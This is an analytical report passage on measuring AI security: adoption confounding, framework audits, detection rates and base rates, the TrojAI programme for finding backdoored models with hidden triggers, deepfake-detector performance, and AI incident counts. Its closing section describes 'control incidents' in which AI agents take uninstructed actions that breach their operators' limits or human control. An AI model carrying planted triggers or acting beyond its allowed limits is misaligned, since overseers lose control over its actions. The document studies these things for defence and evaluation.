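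Confounding can also hide a real benefit. If the guideline prevented half of all incidents at the firms that adopted it, 21% of adopters would report an incident, compared with 18% of non-adopters. An official who compared only these rates might scrap a guideline that was preventing 50 incidents a year. The guideline would have to prevent more than 57% of adopters' incidents for their rate to fall below that of non-adopters.

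Comparing firms of the same size can still be misleading, because security guidance often asks firms to monitor their systems, which makes incidents easier to notice. If small adopters went from noticing 10% of incidents to noticing 30%, and the guideline also halved the number they suffered, 15% of them would report an incident, compared with 10% of other small firms. The guideline would look harmful even though it had prevented incidents and helped firms notice those that remained.

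Selection bias can also make a standard look more effective than it is. Lane (2024), in *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards*, an earlier draft of her report, gives the example of LEED, an American rating scheme for environmentally friendly buildings. The early adopters probably differed from other companies from the start, so simply comparing how innovative the two groups were would overstate the scheme's effect.

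Whether a comparison overestimates or underestimates the effect of AI guidance depends partly on the outcome measured. A company with good engineers is more likely both to follow the guidance and to avoid trouble for other reasons. If the outcome is obvious, such as an attack that forces a chatbot offline, the company's good record will make the guidance look more effective than it is. If the outcome is the quiet theft of a model, the same company may be the only one to notice, which would make the guidance look less effective than it is.

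### Would full compliance be enough?

So far it has been hard to tell whether a guideline works for those who follow it. A company can follow every line and still be exposed if the document omits something important. In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps in three documents: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, an AI and data protection toolkit from the ICO (Britain's data protection regulator), and ALTAI, the European Commission's checklist for trustworthy AI.

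Between May 2023 and May 2024, five researchers read the documents line by line, working separately at first. They recorded a "security concern" wherever following the text as written could weaken security, for example by exposing sensitive data. They then compared their findings and dropped any concerns they could not agree on, and four industry experts checked the results. Each remaining concern received a score from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to cause trouble and a score from 1 to 4 for how serious that trouble would be. The two scores are multiplied to give a risk score of up to 20.

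The researchers found 136 concerns. They calculated that NIST's framework leaves 69.23% of the risks they identified unaddressed, and that 80% of the high-risk concerns in the ICO's toolkit remain unresolved. ALTAI scored highest of the three documents on their index of exposure to attack. Many of the concerns arose because the documents describe processes too vaguely and don't explain how to carry them out.

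These percentages are shares of a list that the researchers drew up themselves, so they do not mean that 69% of attacks on a compliant system would succeed. For example, a standard that covers four of 13 risks leaves 69% unaddressed, but it could still stop most attacks if those four risks account for 80 of every 100. The study did not test attacks on systems that complied with any of the documents, so it shows weaknesses in the texts, but how much they matter in practice is an open question.

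The scores also depend on judgement. A concern that the researchers considered "likely" (4) and "critical" (3) scores 12, but would score 9 if they had chosen "occasional" (3) instead of "likely". Reporting the scores to two decimal places suggests more precision than such choices allow. The readers agreed closely, scoring between 0.84 and 0.90 where 1 is perfect agreement, but people with similar training can agree and still be wrong about what attackers will do.

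Madhavan and colleagues point out that the ICO's toolkit and ALTAI exist to protect people's rights and promote trustworthy AI, and that the fault lies in relying on them for security. "Secure and resilient" is only one of the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in NIST's framework, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*. In July 2024, after the audit ended, NIST added a profile for generative AI with 12 areas of risk and more than 200 suggested actions. An organisation that uses the profile today has much more guidance than the audited text provided. The audit did not cover the 2023 Guidelines or the British code of practice, which deal with security directly, so its percentages do not apply to them.

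The study does support the narrower point that a company can comply fully with a respected AI framework and still have received little advice on some attacks. This can happen even with a security guideline. The access controls in the earlier example make a model's files harder to steal, but they do not stop a paying customer from sending the model thousands of questions and training a copy on its answers, a technique called distillation. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists distillation among the threats that go beyond traditional software security, together with jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and collusion between several AI systems. It proposes that standards specify which components need protection, what threatens each one, and how much protection is adequate.

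The hardest of these to settle is how much protection is adequate, because the answer changes as attackers improve. If a standard requires chatbots to be tested against known jailbreaks, a company whose chatbot passes still complies when attackers invent new jailbreaks the following month. Full compliance then means protection against the threats that the standard's writers knew about, at the level they thought sufficient at the time.

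### What established security schemes show

The case for following guidance starts with how individual safeguards work. Regardless of survey results, a login check that refuses unknown devices will keep out some intruders, and a longer password is harder to guess. Basic protections for the computers that run an AI system are almost the same as in ordinary security. It is harder to tell whether a whole scheme, as organisations follow it in practice, reduces harm.

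Britain's Cyber Essentials is a government-backed certificate for organisations that have basic technical protections in place, such as firewalls and prompt software updates. Insurance claims offer one way to test such a scheme, because an insurer covers both certified and uncertified firms and can compare their claims. Firms also have a reason to tell an insurer about an incident, since they want to be paid, but they may prefer not to tell a regulator.

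Claims data can still mislead if the comparison is unfair. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 certified customers who make 10 claims in a year and 1,000 uncertified customers who make 40. The certified firms make 75% fewer claims. But if they made only 16 claims in the year before they were certified, while the uncertified firms made 40 in both years, then certification coincided with a fall of only about 38%, and the rest of the gap already existed. A fall from 16 claims to 10 could also easily be luck. In addition, some firms seek a certificate just after an incident, which raises their figure for the year before.

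A good result for Cyber Essentials would apply only partly to AI. Many ordinary attacks exploit flaws that the software's maker has already fixed, so installing updates promptly protects a firm against them. No update makes a language model immune to manipulative prompts. The scheme's protections would help against an intruder breaking into the company's network to steal its model, but would do little to stop a customer from talking the chatbot into revealing another customer's order. Insurers would also need enough claims involving AI to see a pattern, which may take years.

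*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared American schemes that make organisations adopt security standards, either by law or as a condition of doing business. The schemes include those for nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards and government contractors. The researchers wanted lessons for companies that build the most advanced AI models, but they could not draw firm conclusions about which approaches produce the best security because there is little public data on how secure the organisations are.

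This gap in public evidence is striking because some of these schemes have existed for decades and protect things far more dangerous than a chatbot. It does not show that the schemes failed. A regulator may keep good data secret to avoid helping attackers, and the absence of a disaster at a nuclear plant is weak evidence either way, because disasters are rare even at badly run plants.

Mitch and colleagues had more evidence on compliance. They found that schemes needed clear requirements, an overseer with enough authority and staff, a way of checking, and penalties or lost benefits for falling short. Where one of these was weak, organisations left more gaps. The electricity grid is the clearest case. For years an industry body ran a voluntary scheme that some companies did not fully follow, and in 2005 Congress gave the body power to enforce its standards.

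Compliance checks can be unreliable. Businesses that handle payment cards must pass scans for known weaknesses, but independent evaluations found that some scanning tools missed such weaknesses, and some businesses obtained certificates while serious flaws remained. The number of federal investigators for health records fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to as few as 60 at one point, while complaints and incidents rose. In 2024 the health department's inspector general concluded that the audits were too narrow to judge how well organisations protected electronic records. Anyone using these schemes to show that compliance improves security would first have to check whether the organisations recorded as compliant really were.

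Some of these lessons apply to AI better than others. The shortage of inspectors may matter less for the few developers of the most advanced models and more for the many thousands of firms that use AI. Faulty scanners are a greater worry, because testers can check ordinary software for known flaws one by one, whereas automated attacks on AI defences have often missed weaknesses that a determined expert found. Outdated rules would also do more damage in AI. An independent review found that the US government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites in more than ten years, and some of the sites considered it no longer relevant. The British, American and other agencies behind the 2023 Guidelines needed to add advice on AI agents within three years.

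The RAND report rates four possible approaches for AI developers by the level of security each would achieve. It rates standards that the government enforces by law "high" and voluntary cooperation between companies and government "low". The ratings follow from sensible reasoning about who would have to comply and how strict the rules could be, but they are predictions. They were informed by 17 interviews, relatively few of them with current employees of AI companies, and by past schemes whose effect on security the researchers could not establish.

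Besides audits and incident reports, the strictest of the four would have government specialists try to break into developers' systems, which could supply better evidence. If they did this before and after the rules took effect, and also tested developers too small for the rules to cover, the results would allow the kind of comparison that Lane recommends. They would also avoid the problem in the OECD's data, because the testers would know about every attack they made, including those the developer missed.

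## What does a detection rate say about real attacks?

A detector is a program that examines events, such as logins or uploaded photographs, and raises an alarm when one looks like an attack. Companies and agencies often report their software's detection rate, which is the share of attacks it detects. Testers know about all of their own attacks, but nobody knows about every attack that real criminals make. A detection rate can be accurate and still be a poor guide to how well the detector will work in daily use.

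### How many alarms are real?

The detection rate is the share of attacks that a detector flags, the false alarm rate is the share of harmless events that it flags, and the base rate is the share of all events that are attacks. Together, these rates determine precision, the share of alarms that are real. ETO's classifier of research papers also had a precision and a detection rate, which was called recall.

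Suppose a bank's systems handle 1,000,000 events in a month, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%. It catches 95 of the attacks, but it also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless events, which is 9,999. Of its 10,094 alarms, 95 are real, so its precision is 0.94%. If an employee spends ten minutes on each alarm, the month's alarms take about 1,680 hours, or most of a year's work for one person.

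With a detection rate *d*, a false alarm rate *f* and a base rate *b*, precision is *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)). When attacks are rare, the false alarm rate affects precision far more than the detection rate does. Catching all 100 attacks would raise the bank's precision only to 0.99%. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one false alarm per 10,500 harmless events.

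In a laboratory test with 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless events, the same detector would produce 950 real alarms and 10 false ones, for a precision of 99%. Researchers have good reason to use so many attacks, because five would be too few to estimate the detection rate reliably. But the precision they measure depends on the mix of attacks and harmless events they chose.

A detector with a precision under 1% can still be useful. The bank's detector flags about 10,000 of a million events, and attacks are roughly a hundred times as common among those as among all the events. That may be good enough for the bank if the next step is easy and harmless, such as asking the customer to log in again. But if the bank freezes the flagged accounts, about 100 innocent customers will lose access to their money for every criminal it stops.

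### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Accuracy is the share of all events, harmful and harmless, that a detector classifies correctly. The bank's detector is 99.0% accurate. A detector that never raised an alarm would classify all 999,900 harmless events correctly and miss only the 100 attacks, so its accuracy would be 99.99%.

Most detectors give each event a score for how suspicious it looks, and the operator picks a threshold above which the detector raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks and produces more false alarms. The table shows how one detector might behave at different thresholds on the bank's million events.

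| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 99 | 49,995 | 0.2% | 95.000% |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 99.000% |
| High | 70% | 0.01% | 70 | 100 | 41% | 99.987% |
| Never raises an alarm | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | – | 99.990% |

Accuracy rises down the table as the detector catches fewer attacks. A minister who set a target for accuracy would therefore favour the bottom row, while one who set a target for the detection rate alone would favour the top row, or a detector that flagged everything and so caught 100% of attacks. A sensible choice depends on how many false alarms are acceptable to stop one more attack, and that number should be different for a bank and a nuclear plant.

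Researchers avoid this choice by plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that the detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless event. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. NIST's *Guardians of Forensic Evidence*, a programme for testing deepfake detectors, bases its planned guidelines on both measures. They are good for comparing detectors, because developers can't improve the result by picking a favourable threshold or mix of events. Because they don't depend on the mix of events, they also leave out the base rate, so the buyer has to account for it separately. If the bank's detector had only its middle setting, its AUC would be 0.97, which would look excellent in a research paper.

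### TrojAI's search for sabotaged models

TrojAI, one of the most thorough government tests of detection, dealt with attacks on AI systems. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the programme in 2020 to detect trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model, for instance by poisoning its training data. A model with a trojan works normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a coloured patch on a road sign or an odd phrase in a question. The detectors had to examine a finished model and estimate the probability that it contained a trojan, so each "event" was a whole model.

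*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes how NIST ran the tests. NIST staff trained clean and sabotaged models and divided them into three sets. They published one set so that the research teams could build their detectors, and kept the other two secret. Teams submitted their detectors as software packages, which NIST ran on its own machines without internet access. A team could submit again roughly every 12 hours and see its score on a public leaderboard. A determined team could use repeated scores to learn about the leaderboard's test set, so NIST held back the third set to check for this.

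NIST first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which averages the negative logarithm of the probability that a detector gave to the correct answer. Lower scores are better, and a confident mistake raises the score sharply. A detector that is right about 95 of 100 models scores about 0.35 if it always claims to be 99.9% sure, but 0.20 if it claims to be 95% sure, even though it finds no more trojans. Teams noticed this and spent a good deal of effort adjusting their probabilities and cutting off the extreme ones. Accurate confidence estimates have some value to users, but the programme mainly wanted to know whether detectors could tell sabotaged models from clean ones, so it switched to AUC.

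Many teams did well by that measure, but their scores depended heavily on the task. One method looked for statistical oddities in a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Its AUC was 0.99 for one group of models that recognise malicious software, 0.72 for another group with a similar purpose, and 0.75 for models that locate objects in pictures. A buyer who saw only the first result would expect far too much of the method on the other two groups.

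NIST and its partners also tested detectors from each of three image-classification rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, on the models from the other two. Some detectors that had done well in their own round did poorly on the others, even though the task was the same. One team's detectors did generalise better with each round, which Reese and colleagues count as a success. NIST also checked one round for gaming. Detectors in that round often did better on the published models than on the secret ones, a sign of overfitting (learning the peculiarities of the examples instead of the general pattern). But they did about equally well on the two secret sets, so the teams had not been extracting answers from the leaderboard.

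In the round of tests on large language models that began in April 2024, the best detectors from four teams each had a perfect AUC of 1.0. But NIST included a sabotaged model in that round only if its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When evaluators tried the four detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to what guessing would give.

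Twelve models is a small sample, and a similar experiment on an earlier question-answering round found only a slight decline in AUC, with a median of less than 0.05. But the attackers in the test were unlike many real attackers. A criminal who can try repeatedly doesn't need a trigger that works 95% of the time. If each try is independent, a trigger that works 30% of the time has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

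False alarms proved hard to define. Clean models sometimes learn shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector can mistake the resulting weaknesses for planted ones. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans. The scoring counts an alarm about such a model as false because nobody sabotaged it, but an attacker may still be able to exploit the weakness. This scoring suits a company that only wants to catch saboteurs, but a company that wants a model nobody can manipulate might find the alarm useful.

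The base rate matters here as much as it does for the bank. Nobody knows how many of the models that developers share online contain trojans. Suppose a company checked 10,000 models, five of which had trojans, using a detector with the bank's rates of 95% and 1%. It would probably flag all or nearly all of the five, along with about 100 clean models. Discarding 100 clean models might be acceptable if there are plenty of alternatives, but it would be a serious loss if each had cost millions to train. That is one reason the programme later worked on removing trojans as well as finding them.

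The programme's final findings are less encouraging than its leaderboards. Detectors that worked for one kind of AI often failed on another without much more work, and nobody could be certain that a trojan had been completely removed. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem, because the possible triggers are too numerous to search and may be abstract ideas instead of fixed phrases. The programme did not cover models with more than seven billion parameters, reasoning models or AI agents, which include most of the systems that governments now worry about. The four perfect scores alone would therefore have given the false impression that the problem was solved.

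### Deepfake detectors in the laboratory and the field

Deepfakes are images, video or audio made or altered with AI to look or sound real. They belong to the other sense of AI security, attacks made with AI. Detectors have scored extremely well on the standard research datasets for years. According to *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a survey of the field, one detector has an AUC of around 0.99 on two controlled datasets but only about 0.80 on WildDeepfake, a less controlled one.

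The fall can be much steeper. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people flagged as possible fakes during 2024. Most came from social media or from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service popular with journalists. Seven labellers decided what was real by tracing original sources and looking for signs of manipulation. When the researchers ran well-known open-source detectors on this material without changing them, the average AUC was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier datasets. Guessing scores 0.5, so a detector that falls by half from nearly 1 has lost almost all of its ability. The best open-source score on any type of material was 0.58.

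People tended to submit items that they could not judge, so the collection is probably harder to classify than an ordinary stream of posts. But the labellers left out whatever they could not classify, which removed some of the hardest cases, and nobody would have flagged a fake that fooled everybody. Audio labels sometimes depended partly on commercial detectors' results, which may make those detectors look more accurate than they are. The labels were fairly reliable, since a second check of a sample found that labellers disagreed about real versus fake in 2.1% of videos and in a smaller share of audio clips and images.

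Commercial detectors did better, though none reached 90% accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) report 82% for the best one, compared with 61% to 69% for three open-source detectors that Chandra and colleagues had retrained on part of the collection. Castaneda and colleagues raised the accuracy of one of the three approaches to 81% by choosing its settings more carefully. So part of the gap between open-source and commercial detectors came from how carefully they were set up. Buyers can't easily use the commercial results, because the vendors' contracts barred Chandra and colleagues from revealing which product got which score.

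These figures can also change meaning when others repeat them. NIST's *GenAI* page for its 2026 deepfake evaluation states that current detectors degrade by 45–50% between academic tests and "operational deployment". That range matches the result of Chandra and colleagues, who ran open-source tools once on a fixed collection. Nobody had deployed those tools, and the commercial tools that organisations are more likely to buy did noticeably better.

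### Government trials of deepfake detection

NIST's *Guardians* programme studies where detectors fail. *Guardians of Forensic Evidence* (Guan, Zhang and Horan, 2024), a presentation of early work, reports tests of two image detectors trained on fakes from older image generators. The tests used fakes from those generators and from newer ones. One detector did poorly on the newer fakes and the other did well, so a fall in detection rate with newer generators is likely but not inevitable. The researchers also blurred and compressed the test images and added noise, since pictures rarely reach an investigator in their original state.

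The programme has since moved towards teaching forensic examiners to run such tests themselves. Under the planned guidelines, examiners would build test sets that resemble their own cases, including poor surveillance footage, and repeat the tests as new threats appear and after each software update. NIST (2026) planned to release a first kit of data and scoring tools in September 2026. Local tests make sense because the share of items that are fake varies so much between settings. If 300 of 1,000 items that reach a forensic laboratory are fake, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate will raise 285 real alarms and 7 false ones, so 98% of its alarms will be right. On a social network, where fakes may be much rarer, most of the same detector's alarms could be wrong.

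The UK Home Office and its partners held a Deepfake Detection Challenge in 2024. According to the UK government's *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public*, teams had eight weeks and about two million real and synthetic items. They made 17 submissions, and solutions from four teams went on to benchmark testing and user trials. One lesson was that data closer to real operations would have helped. For its next project, on a detection tool called EVITA, the government put less weight on volume and built a smaller, reusable "gold standard" dataset.

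A second challenge combined benchmark testing with a live event in January 2026, according to CREST's *UK Home Office Deepfake Detection Challenge* page. The UK government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* reports that more than 350 experts took part, and that a new framework will evaluate detectors on problems such as impersonation, fraud and sexual images made without consent. Neither account gives a detection rate or a false alarm rate for any tool. They show that officials have taken testing seriously, but a police force could not use them to choose between products.

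Both rates matter to the police. Officers told the British team that a single seized phone can hold up to a million images of child abuse. If nearly all of these were genuine, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate would label up to 10,000 real photographs as AI-generated, and investigators who trusted it might stop looking for the children in them. The usual way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold, but the detector would then miss more generated images, and officers would spend time searching for children who don't exist.

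### Why scores fall outside the test

New generators are the most obvious cause. A detector learns the traces that particular programs leave, and the next program may not leave them. Some older datasets contain fakes that a person could spot at once, such as faces that are not centred on their heads. Retraining on recent fakes helps for a while. Chandra and colleagues retrained detectors on 60% of their collection and tested them on the other 40%, but both parts came from the same year, so the result is weak evidence of how those detectors would handle the fakes of 2026.

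The 2024 collection is also more varied than many research datasets, which show one person in a single scene or contain only English speech. It covers 52 languages and content ranging from political speeches to pictures of crowds. Chandra and colleagues suspect that detectors relied on patterns that happened to distinguish real from fake in the research datasets but don't exist elsewhere. A detector could, for instance, learn to treat sharp pictures as real because the real pictures in its training data came from a better camera.

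Attackers also adapt to detectors. The identity-checking company Sumsub found that simple changes to an image's quality defeat most open-source deepfake detectors, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*. To account for more capable attackers, NIST's *GenAI* evaluation includes synthetic images that its staff have altered to deceive detectors while keeping them convincing to people. In its work on AI agents, NIST has also found that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist adaptive attackers. Such adaptation probably explains little of the collapse in scores on the 2024 collection, because most people who post a fake want to fool other people and may never have thought about a detector. Scores could be lower still against criminals who try to evade detectors.

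### Rates that nobody can measure in daily use

The bank could calculate its detection rate of 95% because the example gave the number of attacks. In daily use, it would see 10,094 alarms and find that 95 were real, but it would not know whether its detector had missed five attacks or 500.

Despite this problem, the bank can measure precision in operation, because staff can investigate the alarms or a random sample of them. It can also closely estimate the false alarm rate by dividing its false alarms by the total number of events, because almost all events are harmless. The problem remains for the detection rate, which is the figure that suppliers most like to advertise.

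When a company reports a detection rate from its own operations, it usually counts only the attacks that somebody eventually found. If there are 200 attacks in a year, and the detector flags 90, customers report 10 and nobody ever notices the other 100, the company can truthfully say that it detected 90% of known attacks, although it detected 45% of all of them. If customers had no way to report attacks, the company's rate would rise to 100%, even though its detector had flagged the same 90 attacks.

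Checking a random sample of the events that raised no alarm is a poor way to estimate missed attacks when attacks are rare. The bank has about 990,000 such events, and its staff might examine 10,000 and find no attacks. That is the expected result if the bank missed five attacks, but it would still happen about 5% of the time if the bank missed 300. The sample is therefore consistent with a detection rate of 95% or of about 24%. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of five missed attacks, staff would have to examine around 446,000 events. Sampling works much better in a forensic laboratory, where fakes may be a third of the material.

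Even the number of deepfakes in circulation is uncertain. The earlier British account projected that eight million would be shared in 2025, up from 500,000 in 2023. The later one, from February 2026, reports that around eight million were shared. The projection may have been right, but counting deepfakes requires recognising them, and neither account explains how anyone did so. Any precision a supplier calculates from such a base rate is therefore also a guess.

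### What planted attacks can and cannot fix

An organisation that doesn't know how many real attacks it faces can still measure a detection rate by attacking itself. If a bank secretly sends 100 fake voice recordings to its own call centre and staff stop 80, the detection rate for those recordings is 80%, and the rate for similar recordings could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 87%. The test covers the whole process, including whether the detector was switched on and whether anybody acted on the alarm. Repeating it every few months would show whether performance is getting worse.

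Planted attacks can also give a rough estimate of how many real ones succeeded. Suppose the bank stopped 40 real voice fraud attempts in the same period. If it stops 80% of all attempts, there were about 50, and about 10 succeeded. This estimate assumes that real recordings are as easy to detect as planted ones. If criminals use better software and the bank stops only 40% of their attempts, there were about 100 and about 60 succeeded, but the planted test would give the same result.

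TrojAI shows how easily test attacks can differ from real ones. Its evaluators first gave language models trojans with fixed trigger phrases, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer". The training affected the models so strongly that one given the word "mercury" would complete the phrase, which made the trojan very easy to find. They had to devise a subtler method, in which the trigger changed the content of the answer, for example by adding an advertisement for an invented product.

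Another experiment used a simple classifier that reads a model's internal signals to detect when a trojan is active. Its average AUC was 0.998 when the model had learned to give the malicious response immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come at any later point. The classifier was the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the testers chose to plant the trojans.

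Testers can plant only attacks they have thought of. They can reduce this problem by paying outsiders to evade the detector, copying recent real cases, and including weak attacks as well as strong ones. They also have to keep the details secret, as NIST did, because a supplier that knows which recordings the test will use can tune its product to catch those and little else.

A secret test set becomes known over time and needs renewing, which makes trends harder to read. If a detector catches 90% of the planted fakes one year and 80% of a new set the next, the detector may have got worse or the fakes may have got better. Running it on both sets in the second year would distinguish these explanations. If it still catches 90% of the old set, it has not got worse, and the ten-point fall shows how much harder the new fakes are for it to catch.

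## What does a change in the number of reported incidents mean?

A government might reasonably prefer incident records to tests with planted attacks as a sign of whether AI security is improving, because the records cover real events rather than attacks invented by testers. But an incident is recorded only if somebody notices it and reports it to the record keepers, and how often people do either can change from year to year.

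### The main counts

Stanford HAI's 2026 survey draws on two public databases. The AI Incident Database, started in 2020, collects documented cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Human editors review each submission and decide whether AI was involved enough for it to qualify. They recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022. The count was 233 for 2024 and rose 55% to 362 for 2025.

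The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to search news reports in many languages. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, its highest monthly figure, and averaged 326 a month over six months. The January count alone was higher than the AI Incident Database's total for all of 2025. At 326 a month, the OECD monitor would record almost eleven times that total in a year.

Stanford HAI uses the smaller database as its main source because the records there are more reliable and stable. Human review also slows the database's growth, and the database leans towards English-language media and incidents that attract a lot of attention. The editors keep adding cases to past years, so the total of 362 may still rise, and a recent count for 2026 will probably be too low by comparison.

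Both databases cover far more than AI security. Stanford HAI gives three examples from 2025. The chatbot Grok produced antisemitic messages after its developer relaxed its safety filters. Fraudsters used deepfakes of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to persuade fans that they were in a relationship with him. A wave of fake shopping sites imitated Joann Fabrics, a bankrupt American retailer. The last two are attacks made with AI, but none of the three is a clear case of an attack on an AI system. A combined total could rise because of careless product updates even while fraud was falling.

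The totals are also a poor measure of the number of victims. If an editor enters the fake shops as one incident, they add as much to the count as a single forged photograph.

### What a count is made of

The number of reported incidents is the product of three quantities:

reported incidents = incidents that occurred × share detected × share of detected incidents that somebody reports

Suppose that a country has 100 incidents one year and 80 the next, and that its companies become much better at noticing them.

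| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that occurred | 100 | 80 |
| Share detected | 20% | 50% |
| Incidents detected | 20 | 40 |
| Share of those reported | 50% | 50% |
| **Reported incidents** | **10** | **20** |

Suppose incidents fall by a fifth, but the number reported doubles because detection has improved. If a minister had funded the better detection, the official figures would make it look as if the money had made things worse. The reported number can just as easily fall while incidents rise. If incidents rose from 100 to 160 while the share detected fell from 20% to 10%, the number reported would fall from 20 to 16.

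The same arithmetic applies to the rise from 233 to 362. If the database captured 10% of all incidents in both years, the true number rose from 2,330 to 3,620. If it captured 10% in the first year and 15.5% in the second, the true number did not change. If the share doubled to 20%, the true number fell by 22%. We can't tell from the database alone which of these happened, and a rise from 10% to 15.5% is plausible in a year when newspapers paid more attention to AI.

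Counts of attacks made with AI also depend on someone recognising that AI played a part. GAO's November assessment, *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), describes an attack in February 2026 by a person with little skill who used several commercial AI services. The attacker reportedly got into devices using weak passwords stolen in past incidents, and the devices asked for no second proof of identity. A victim could have reported that a stranger had logged in with a valid password without suspecting AI. If victims report 1,000 such break-ins every year and recognise the use of AI in 5% of them at first and 15% later, the number of "AI incidents" triples from 50 to 150.

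GAO's other example has no obvious victim. In June 2026 investigators found that an attacker had used several AI agents to test malicious code against security products and learn how to avoid detection. Whether this counts as an incident depends on the rules of whoever is counting. GAO took both examples from industry reporting, so even US congressional auditors relied on what companies had noticed and chosen to publish.

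Two overlapping lists of incidents can give a rough estimate of how many both have missed. If one list has 40 incidents, another has 60, and 12 appear on both, the second list found 30% of the incidents on the first. If its 60 incidents are also 30% of all incidents, there were 200, and 112 of them are on neither list. The method assumes that the lists find incidents independently. Two databases that both depend on the news will tend to find the same famous cases, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out incidents that had no chance of reaching a journalist.

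### Comparing incidents with use

More people use AI every year, so the number of incidents could rise even if each use became safer. Road deaths can also rise because people drive more, so they are usually divided by the distance driven. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a proposal for insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to calculate a similar rate for the most advanced AI systems.

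Their incident index is the average of four series, most of them measured from a starting value of 1 in 2023:

- entries in the AI Incident Database that involve generative or advanced AI;
- OpenAI's published figures on notices it received, content it acted against and child-protection reports it made;
- Anthropic's published figures on accounts it banned and child-protection reports it made;
- lawsuits involving generative or advanced AI, 173 of them in three years.

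A second index tracks use by combining the number of people using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, the number of ChatGPT messages, the amount of text and other data that models process, and the amount businesses spend on access to models. Business spending gets double weight because the other series mostly reflect consumer use.

By 2025 the incident index was 3.8 times its 2023 level and the usage index was 19.3 times its 2023 level, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% on this measure. Trout and colleagues recalculated this ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two series each time, and it fell in 44 of the recalculations. In the exception, the incident index included only the two companies' own disclosures, and the ratio rose sharply, partly because much of the 2023 data was missing.

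The finding that use is growing faster than recorded incidents is fairly secure. Its meaning for safety is less clear, because the ratio also depends on the share of incidents that somebody detects and reports. An 80% fall in recorded incidents per use could mean that each use became five times safer, or that each use is as dangerous as before but the share of incidents recorded fell to a fifth of its earlier level. The truth probably lies somewhere in between. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting in the AI Incident Database is growing as mishaps with AI become too ordinary to be news, and that businesses keep quiet about failures to protect their reputations.

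The company figures err in the other direction. A company that spends more on detection finds more violations. Trout and colleagues describe the construct validity of their index as weak, and warn that the index mixes harm that occurred with misuse that a company stopped and claims that a court has yet to judge. The index goes up, for example, when Anthropic bans a fraudster's account before he has cheated anyone.

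A company's own count may have little to do with harm. In 2024 OpenAI removed a feature that let search engines find shared ChatGPT conversations, and deleted the links in bulk. Those deletions made up more than 80% of the actions it took on its own initiative that year. Trout and colleagues sensibly left them out, but a government that used the published totals would have recorded a huge rise in misuse in 2024 and a fall in 2025.

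The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller change than the headline result. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by about 12%.

A falling ratio can also offer little reassurance, because the incident index nearly quadrupled in two years. The index gives a wrongly promised refund the same weight as a death. Trout and colleagues point out that the worst cases seem to be getting worse, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025 and 2026. A firm deciding whether to buy an AI system may care most about the risk of each use, while a health ministry or police force has to deal with the total.

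### Incidents without an attacker

Some of the most discussed incidents of 2026 had no human attacker. Companies were testing AI agents, and the agents did things nobody had asked for. In October, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, named this kind of event an "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach either its operator's limits or the measures that keep a human in charge.

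National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* distinguishes control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target. An action does not qualify as a control incident if an attacker caused it, for example by hiding instructions in a web page the agent reads. The term "near-miss" covers events that could foreseeably have become control incidents but did not.

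Suppose that an agent tries to send a customer's file to a stranger. If it does so on its own and the file leaks, that is a control incident. If a criminal tricked it, the leak belongs in the statistics on cyberattacks, so the total for control incidents depends on how leaks are classified. If a filter blocked the message, it is a near-miss. Better filters may turn incidents into near-misses, so a government should want both numbers. A fall in incidents with a steady number of near-misses suggests that the filters work. If both fall, the agents may be behaving better, or people may have stopped looking for incidents.

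Strictly speaking, control incidents fall outside both senses of AI security, since no one is attacking the AI system or using it to attack others. But they often look just like attacks to the affected organisation, and an agency that left them out of its figures would miss some real break-ins.

### How long do incidents stay hidden?

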